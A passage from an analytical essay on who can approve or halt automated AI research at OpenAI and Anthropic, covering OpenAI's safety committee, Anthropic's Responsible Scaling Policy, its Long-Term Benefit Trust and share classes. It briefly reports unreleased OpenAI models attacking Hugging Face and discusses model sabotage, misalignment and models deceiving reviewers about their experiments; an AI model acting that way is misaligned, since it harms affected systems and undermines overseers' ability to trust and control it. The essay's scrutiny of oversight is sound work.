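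The attorneys general foresaw the problem and required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version, which calls for two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who are not on the commercial board. California's requires that "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, an existing director should have given up a commercial seat, and appointing a newcomer does not meet the requirement. Neither office seems likely to go to court over that word, but adding Christiano did not reduce the overlap between the boards, as moving an existing director would have.

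Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from the commercial company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

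On safety issues, the law gives these directors only one duty, whichever board they are on. The overlap between the boards therefore does less damage than it would if they also owed the commercial company a duty to make money from a risky model. But it still means most of them hear management's plans as directors of the business, and they may well have supported a project in that role before they judge it on the committee.

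### Whether the power reaches research inside the company

The committee can clearly hold back a release. It is less clear whether it can stop OpenAI from using a model for its own research. The clause on halting releases gives the weakest support for that power, because it names halting a release as the most the committee may require. OpenAI could argue that an order to stop a training run goes further. On a more natural reading, halting a release is the most drastic example the drafters had in mind, and "mitigation measures" also covers conditions on in-house work. For example, the committee might require people to review a model's experiments, or require OpenAI to keep the model away from certain systems.

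The oversight clause is broader and covers safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development must include training, and OpenAI also uses "deployment" for in-house use, as in the Preparedness Framework's phrase "large-scale internal deployment". The committee's approval right covers safety and security actions "as described above", which refers back to this clause. On the wording alone, that right extends to safety decisions about training and internal use.

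However, the approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI had described was about launches. In 2024 it planned for management to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. If OpenAI had never asked the committee to approve a research programme, it could argue that the contract does not require it to do so now. Managers could also regard the choice of who or what runs experiments as ordinary research planning, not as an action "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording, which might settle both points.

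The Preparedness Framework also lets the board reverse a decision made under it or order a different course, and it covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only in-house. A reviewer of the April 2025 text, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company but thought the safeguards too loosely specified to be much of a commitment. OpenAI wrote the text before the restructuring, so it refers to a single board. The Foundation's board has the better claim to the power to overrule decisions, since it appoints and can remove the commercial directors.

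OpenAI's conduct supports the broader reading. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased, and the company said that the committee would oversee the investigation. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue later that the committee has no role in overseeing in-house work. The committee can therefore almost certainly demand information about automated research and attach conditions to it. It can probably also forbid such research, but a determined management could contest that.

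### The test case

Suppose again that OpenAI wants its best model to choose, launch and judge the training experiments for the next one. If the model is new, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, though the published procedure does not require anyone to wait for the group. It might rate the model High for self-improvement, check the security controls, ask for a report on safeguards against misalignment and recommend that people review the larger experiments. Altman or his delegate accepts, weakens or ignores that advice, and the model starts work.

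The committee might still hear about the project, because management is supposed to give it "visibility into processes" and Kolter and Christiano can attend the commercial board's meetings. But OpenAI has not published a rule requiring management to tell either board before such a project begins. Members who learned of it and objected could demand reports and then require changes. By then the model might have been running for weeks, and the company might have planned its next product around the results. Internal research also has no launch date to set a deadline for the committee's questions, as a release does, and each week of delay makes the project harder to stop.

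If OpenAI gives more work to a model it has already assessed, the committee could still ask about the change, but someone would first have to know about it.

### A veto or a backstop

The committee arguably has a strong veto, at least over releases. It can refuse on its own judgement, its members must not consider shareholders' interests when they do so, and a state can go to court if OpenAI takes the power away. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the restructuring envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. But Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

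In May 2026, testifying in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter said the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. A veto also affects what managers do when nobody uses it, because those who expect awkward questions prepare better answers or drop the plan.

A more serious objection is that a committee that acts only after management has decided is a backstop, not an approver. The project goes ahead unless the committee steps in, so the committee has to notice every dangerous decision itself. An approver can rely on managers to bring decisions to it, because projects wait for its approval.

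The objection is overstated for major releases. Kolter testified about questions that the committee asked "prior to final review", which suggests that it normally reviews major launches beforehand. It then acts as an approver, even though the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive. There is no sign of a comparable review for automated research. The committee's members are part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, the chair of both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Given this division, managers would have little reason to take a research plan to the Foundation.

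The committee's five part-time members could approve the few decisions that matter most, such as letting a model direct a large share of the training runs for its successor. If they had to approve every experiment, they would either delay harmless work or approve whatever they were sent. The committee may not need a new agreement to take on this role. If its power to require mitigation measures covers in-house work, it could require OpenAI to get its consent before starting any such programme. OpenAI would then have to comply or explain to two attorneys general why the committee's authority doesn't cover internal work.

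## Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer jointly approve each Risk Report, in which the company assesses the risk from its models and argues that the benefits justify it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous too.

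### From draft to signature

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Anthropic then asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders as well. Amodei and the officer receive the draft with all these comments. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and, in the same step, decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans". Anthropic has committed to promptly sending the board and the Trust the decision, the report and the staff's comments, but this commitment does not cover the outsiders' comments.

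Both executives have to approve, so on a plain reading either can refuse. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

The exception concerns marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the risk its models add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. For example, Anthropic might conclude that its next model could help cause a catastrophe, but that a rival was about to release one just as dangerous. If that comparison played a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust would each have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic was right to single out this argument, because every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

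However, someone has to judge when the comparison plays a "major role", and the officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The officer could therefore rule on whether their own decision needs anyone else's consent. If Anthropic concludes that the risk is low in absolute terms, as it did with METR's agreement for its mid-July models, the two executives' approval is enough.

The Trust's consent would also count for more than the board's. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found that in early October one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. So Dario Amodei and the two other directors not chosen by the Trust could have outvoted the three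 directors it had chosen. This was before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

### The responsible scaling officer

Besides approving reports, the officer is responsible for proposing changes to the policy, overseeing how staff carry it out and whether they have the resources to do so, checking major contracts against it, and dealing with reports of breaches. One person therefore helps write the rules and decides what they mean and whether a project complies. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

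Anthropic describes the officer only as a designated member of staff. Its policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or whom they report to. If the officer is an executive, they would ordinarily report to the chief executive, which would weaken their power to refuse.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Anthropic does not name the officer in the current policy, so it is unclear whether Kaplan still holds the post. If he does, the approver owns part of Anthropic and belongs to the Founder LLC, through which the founders exercise their voting control. He may also be judging research he helped plan.

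There are still good reasons to give such a person the job. Kaplan helped establish the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, and he could probably tell whether a promising result from an automated experiment was real. An insider can also decide a question the same day it comes up, while a committee of outsiders would need a briefing first. And a co-founder may find it easier than a hired compliance manager to refuse the chief executive, because the chief executive could not dismiss him without a serious rift among the founders.

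These advantages matter most for factual questions, such as what a model can do or whether its monitoring works. Technical knowledge does not settle whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and a large shareholder would receive much of the benefit while the public bore most of the risk. Anthropic could leave the factual questions to the officer and ask someone without shares to decide about the risk, but the same two executives currently decide both.

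### A threshold met in advance

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

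Expectations are a reasonable basis for a safety decision, because test scores can confirm that research has sped up only after it has happened. They are also much harder for anyone else to check. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated from the company's own figures that it was 1.97 times, and outsiders could at least dispute that number. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind in November, or how much faster it expects research to become.

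Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned from an amendment to a prospectus that the company expected runaway self-improvement to start. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. It may not have to commission an external review yet, because that duty depends on a Risk Report covering a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic believes that none has.

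### The board's committee and the Trust's new powers

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Trust, rather than the founders, elected both. Neither has a background in AI research, but Narasimhan has experience needing approval before an experiment begins, because Novartis usually cannot test a new drug on people without a regulator's permission.

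The committee's published powers differ greatly from those of its apparent counterpart, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's committee can hold back a release, a power OpenAI has promised in writing to two attorneys general. Anthropic's policy does not mention its committee, even among the recipients of Risk Reports. A board committee has whatever authority the board delegates to it, and without a published charter outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's can stop a project or only discuss it.

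The Trust has a clearer role. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, let them request an external review of a Risk Report, and get their approval of the reviewers. The briefings cover model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses. The trustees can ask for a review of a whole report or of specific sections, and can choose whether it is public or private.

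A review is valuable to the trustees because most of them come from other fields. The newest is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The right to call in specialists makes up for some of this lack of safety expertise. Anthropic's rules require reviewers to have experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see the report almost in full and may criticise Anthropic in public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

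The Trust can also require a review when a report on a model past the research threshold is heavily redacted, if it decides that the public version omits too much. The board, the chief executive and the officer can each do the same, so management cannot avoid the review by disagreeing with the trustees.

However, the reviewers normally get the report after Amodei and the officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company intends to work towards finishing reviews before the directors and trustees consider the report, but has not committed to it. Until then, a review can embarrass Anthropic into changing course, but work can continue during the review.

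### Nine versions in under three years

The Trust's powers are part of a policy that Anthropic has often rewritten. The first version, published in September 2023, set out levels of model ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

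Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic disclosed then that it had broken its own rules in small ways during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic also preferred a new approach over having its board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed so often. In each case Anthropic changed the rule to fit its practice, though the changes were defensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one, and the company deserves credit for publishing its lapses.

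The commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards remained in place after that rewrite and two smaller ones in 2025. In the second 2025 rewrite, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from a model able to automate entry-level research was sabotage by the model itself inside the company.

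On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause, and turned the most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

Four more versions had appeared by July. In April, after readers found the text unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, but the earlier commitment was meant to make Anthropic pause even when it would rather not.

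Amodei and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. If the same procedure governed the February rewrite, the directors had to approve the end of the pause commitment, while the trustees had to be consulted but could not veto it. The board could likewise take back the powers that the Trust gained in April. The trustees have some protection because they elect a majority of the board, but the directors they elect do not have to do what they ask. Anthropic can also change the policy without warning the public, since it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

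### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic says it dropped the commitment because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

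Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to public policy. In June it supported a pause only on the condition that several well-funded leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the technology has great benefits and can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

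Some critics doubt the company's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mowshowitz noted that, in the prospectus, Anthropic makes automating its own research central to its business plan and expects to lose to rivals if it fails. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argue that Anthropic has pushed the industry towards self-improving AI. If they are right, a pause by Anthropic would slow its rivals too, because they would feel less pressure to keep up.

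Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds the field up, but writes that it also lets Anthropic raise standards across the industry. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on competitors copying good practices because candidates and customers reward them. If that works for safety research and outside evaluators, it might also work for a pause. A rival can copy an evaluation programme for little money, but to copy a pause it would have to give up the lead it gained when Anthropic paused.

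An indefinite halt by one company could have the effects Anthropic fears, but a delay of weeks probably would not, and Anthropic has since chosen such a delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic may extend it in January if the work is not far enough along. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to think the delay ruinous. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August. Two leading competitors have thus each slowed down alone within four months, which weakens the claim that no company can risk doing so, at least for a short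 time.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the unconditional commitment with three that depend on what its rivals do. Two can require it to delay a model that has passed the research threshold, one if Anthropic is clearly ahead and the other if all its rivals at that level are more careful. Anthropic can end a delay based on its lead once it no longer believes the lead is significant. Under the third commitment, if one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

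None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic would answer that waiting while its rivals continue achieves the least in that case. This answer is consistent, but it leaves the commitments weakest when people outside the company would most want them.

The November finding may already have brought the first commitment closer to applying, since that commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". It would still apply only if the company had clear evidence of its lead, and Anthropic's executives would judge that evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it leads and will have to use its best judgement. It also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, and the six-week delay suggests that it means this.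 But management chose that delay and is free to end it.

### Whether anyone outside management must agree

In the test case, Anthropic would put its best model in charge of the training experiments for the next one. In late November, Amodei introduced the company's first announced waiting period before such work, as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reported that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

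The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model starts work. It does not give anyone new the right to object, and the project can begin when it ends. The wait starts when training finishes, so it would not apply if Anthropic gave a much larger research role to a model it had been using for months.

Staff would probably review the model before deploying it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this review process in its analysis of misaligned models. The report also includes Claude's review of that analysis. Claude may well notice errors that tired staff miss, but it is an odd choice of independent reviewer because the analysis assesses whether models like it can be trusted.

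The responsible scaling officer would then approve the project, if it counts as a "relevant" development decision, and Amodei could approve it as chief executive. The trustees might hear about it at their next briefing, and the directors might hear about it when management told them. If the trustees were worried, they could ask for an external review, but the model could keep running experiments in the meantime. The board could order management to stop, as any board can, but the policy does not require management to ask the board first.

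Ordinarily, nobody outside management has to approve a project. The marginal-risk rule could change that, but it requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report, not a particular project. If the project began between reports, they might be voting on work that was already well under way. Anthropic has not explained what would happen to the project if they refused.

According to Nolan, Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait across the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. External reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, so even a review that began the day training finished would still be under way when Anthropic's own 14-day wait ended. With 60 days, the reviewers could finish and the trustees could read their findings before the model started work.

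## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

The trustees could not order Anthropic to call off the project, even if they read a damning review before the model started work. They can, however, choose and remove most of the directors, who supervise the executives. How much influence this gives them depends on whether their decisions about directors stay in effect and on who can take the power away.

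### One share and four directors

At an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have good reason to look after stockholders first. Anthropic explained in 2023 that becoming a public benefit corporation had not solved this problem, because its directors could now weigh the public interest but the public still could not remove a director who ignored it. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no money at stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls a special class of shares the Trust's foundation.

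Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Most trusts manage property for particular people, but a purpose trust exists to serve an aim. This trust has the same aim as Anthropic, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and the trustees must use their powers to serve it. They would therefore be acting within their duties if they replaced a director for approving a reckless experiment.

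The Trust holds one share of Class T stock. It held 1,000 until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one without changing their power. The share gives the Trust no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but it lets the Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic phased this power in, and according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to elect all four only since February 2026.

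Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. In October, loops gave two examples from the charter then in force: Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model, and a majority of its shares changing hands. The Trust cannot forbid either action, but with enough warning it can press its directors to vote no. Using a model for Anthropic's own research does not transfer the model to anyone, so the test case would probably not require notice.

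Some accounts credit the Trust with more power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions. The Trust can block a decision directly under the Responsible Scaling Policy, when a Risk Report relies heavily on the danger from competitors' models. Otherwise it has to work through the directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Letting a model run the company's experiments surely falls under one of these, so the trustees have no general right to approve it.

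### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which gives the company a chance to comment. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

The trust now has four members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in the summer, and Anthropic presented the appointment as a way to anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, joined in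 October. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

The fifth seat is probably still empty. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. There is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to avoid a fight with the executives, and the ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive.

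Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. Of the others, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson ran nonprofits (Evidence Action and Effective Ventures US, respectively), and Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The last was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present trustees cover the last three well, but none of them made a career in AI safety. They could fill the empty seat with someone who has, but a two-two split among the four would leave no majority to elect anyone.

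### A vote with an empty seat

One of the Trust's four board seats was also vacant in October. Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, had held it until he resigned in May. The Trust had filled the other three with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and the two members of the safety and risk committee, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

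The Trust appointed Narasimhan in mid-April. If the membership given in loops is correct, the Trust's directors were a majority for only the few weeks until Kreps left.

The empty Trust seat matters most when the Trust directors disagree with the other three. Suppose Anthropic's case for an automated research project rested on the danger from competitors' models, so that the board had to approve the Risk Report. If every Trust director voted against the report and the other three directors voted for it, a full board would reject it by four votes to three. With the seat empty, the vote would be tied at three to three.

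A tied motion normally fails, but Dario Amodei's casting vote as chief executive could have broken the tie, so that the board approved a report he had already approved as an executive. He would have had no casting vote if he had a conflict of interest. A Trust director might have argued that he did, but this would have been a difficult argument to make because conflict rules mostly concern money and personal relationships.

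If the Trust directors instead try to halt a project that is already running, their motion fails on a tie with or without a casting vote, and the project continues. The vacancy alone was therefore enough to stop them from halting a project, and the casting vote also took away their ability to withhold approval.

The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relayed a report by TechCrunch. It is unclear whether the Trust has filled it since, or whether the casting vote survived in the new charter Anthropic adopted for the listing. If it did, the problem could recur even with a full board, because the vote could again be three to three if one Trust director were ill or had to withdraw over a conflict of interest. If one Trust director agreed with management, the project would win four to three without a casting vote.

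### Who could overrule the Trust before the listing

Anthropic designed the Trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this "failsafe" in 2023, when it wrote that most changes to the Trust would need agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It did not give the size of the required supermajority, but said it would rise as the Trust gained board seats, because Anthropic expected to have more experience by then and less need to revise the design.

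When loops examined the company's charter, the only way to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the Trust itself and of supermajorities of several classes of stock. The way to dismantle the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. A separate voting agreement was also secret, and loops thought it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. In June, Fortune (2026) called the power of a supermajority of investors to end the Trust a "kill switch", in an article on a paper in which Anthropic's structure was nevertheless judged preferable to OpenAI's.

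The trust agreement is now public. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) identifies Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 as the trust and founder agreements. Critics had wanted to see the trust agreement for years, and loops had asked for it weeks before the filing, arguing that people should know who controls increasingly capable AI models.

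### Founders and employees after the listing

The listing split ownership from control among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other three seats | No |
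| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Founder LLC belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the 50.1%, so four of them can decide any general vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

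The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic can also issue any amount of new stock without diluting that vote. The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. Class T has no expiry date.

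The 50.1% does not by itself let the founders choose or dismiss the Trust's directors. They also could not easily amend the charter to remove the Trust's seats, because Delaware law ordinarily gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. However, Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to staff but not to the founders, and which they lose if they join a competitor.

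This moved the power to override the Trust to the people who run Anthropic and work there. The earlier failsafe worked through stockholders, many of whom were investors, but after the listing several of the largest, including Amazon and Google, held stock without general votes. Investors who wanted Anthropic to release a profitable but dangerous product would now find it harder to remove a Trust that stood in the way. A dispute over automated research is different, because the founders and employees would probably have planned the project and their shares would gain from its success.

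Employees would not necessarily side with the founders. Some work on safety, and a few prominent researchers have left over the company's direction. They may also understand the risk of an automated experiment better than the trustees. But they would be voting on whether to overrule a body that was getting in the way of their own work. In November 2023, OpenAI staff helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman without the formal vote that Anthropic's employees have.

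### The seat that decides the majority

According to 凤凰网, the employees' vote can also affect one of the four seats that the Trust normally controls, called the "designated" seat. When the Trust nominates someone to it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees. Zinner, writing after the listing, also describes one Trust seat as needing extra approval.

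The Trust can freely fill three of the seven seats, and the founders' share can fill three. The seventh seat gives the Trust its majority, so whoever settles a dispute over that seat decides which side has four.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can start that process to contest the Trust's majority. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but exempts "controlled" companies, in which one holder has power over the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its directors, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

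Some check of this kind is defensible, because without one, four trustees who elect each other and answer to no voters could install a majority of directors and replace the chief executive. If they did so on bad information, or under the influence of a competitor or a government, nobody else would have an ordinary way to stop them. But the check need not involve a co-founder. The independent directors, including those the Trust had elected, could have decided when to call the employee vote.

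If the founders leave and the Class F share lapses, the directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. But it may not be able to replace directors as quickly as the Class T share allows now, because stockholders of a Delaware company can ordinarily remove directors with staggered terms only for cause. Unless the charter exempts the Trust's directors, the trustees would have to wait for a term to end before replacing someone over a disagreement about safety.

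### A powerless Trust?

The best-known criticism of the Trust was written before outsiders could read its terms. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The worry was that anyone who read the trust agreement would see at once that the Trust had no real authority.

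One piece of Stein-Perlman's evidence was the designers' statement that the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. This is weak evidence that they could control the trustees, because the right would matter only if the trustees broke the rules. Someone has to hold it, since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take neglectful trustees to court.

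The point about the override was much stronger, and Anthropic responded by explaining why it had included one. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it up as an example to others. Few people get such a structure right on the first attempt, so Anthropic wanted one that was hard to undo but could still be corrected.

That answer justifies having an override, but not giving it to any particular group. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that its safety committee would have authority, and if it broke that promise, it would have to answer to officials with no stake in its products. Anthropic could have required a court's approval, or an independent finding that the trustees had failed in their duty, before anyone changed the Trust. It left the decision first with stockholders and now, on Mowshowitz's reading, with founders and employees.

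The Trust still has some power. It has put three of the current directors on the board, and the founders need the employees' help to overrule it. A staff vote on whether to overrule the company's own safeguard would very likely leak, and politicians, customers and some researchers would want to know why the founders had called it. The founders would have to value a project very highly to accept that scrutiny. The Trust is therefore fairly safe from outside investors and from a founder acting alone, but it has little protection if the founders and most of the staff agree that the trustees are wrong.

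Stein-Perlman later added that a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well, because the trustees exist to act against people with enormous incentives. Real power in an AI company may also differ from power on paper, as OpenAI's directors discovered. Even if the agreement were published, it would take a serious dispute to show whether Anthropic's directors would follow the Trust's lead and whether employees would accept the result.

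Mowshowitz's objection that the Trust is a good governance body and not an AI safety body is more about the Trust's members than its powers. Experience in public health, central banking and national security helps them judge whether a prospective director is honest and competent, but helps less in judging whether the director was right to believe a model's own report of its experiments. Stubbs is the partial exception. Kahn reported that Stubbs uses AI in research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted work when models give different answers to the same question. A committee would face a similar problem with a research programme that a model had run, though deciding whether the model is trying to deceive anyone is a different problem.

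As of October, none of the three Trust directors had a background in AI research. So even if the trustees don't need to evaluate experiments themselves, they had not picked directors who can. The empty board seat could go to someone with that background.

### What the Trust could do about the research project

Suppose the trustees learn at one of their regular briefings that Anthropic plans to put its best model in charge of the experiments for the next model. Kahn describes the trustees as advising the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, so they would probably start by telling Amodei that they objected. This could take a day, and he might well listen, since he has already delayed a training run, but he wouldn't have to.

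They could also object in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. A critical commentary would embarrass Anthropic, but it would come too late to affect a project that began in the months after the previous report.

The trustees would need the board to make a binding decision. They could ask the directors they had elected to propose a halt, which would pass by four votes to three if the Trust had filled all four of its seats and those directors all agreed. This might take only days, because directors can meet at short notice. But the trustees would have to convince all four, who would also be hearing from executives who knew far more about the project than the trustees did.

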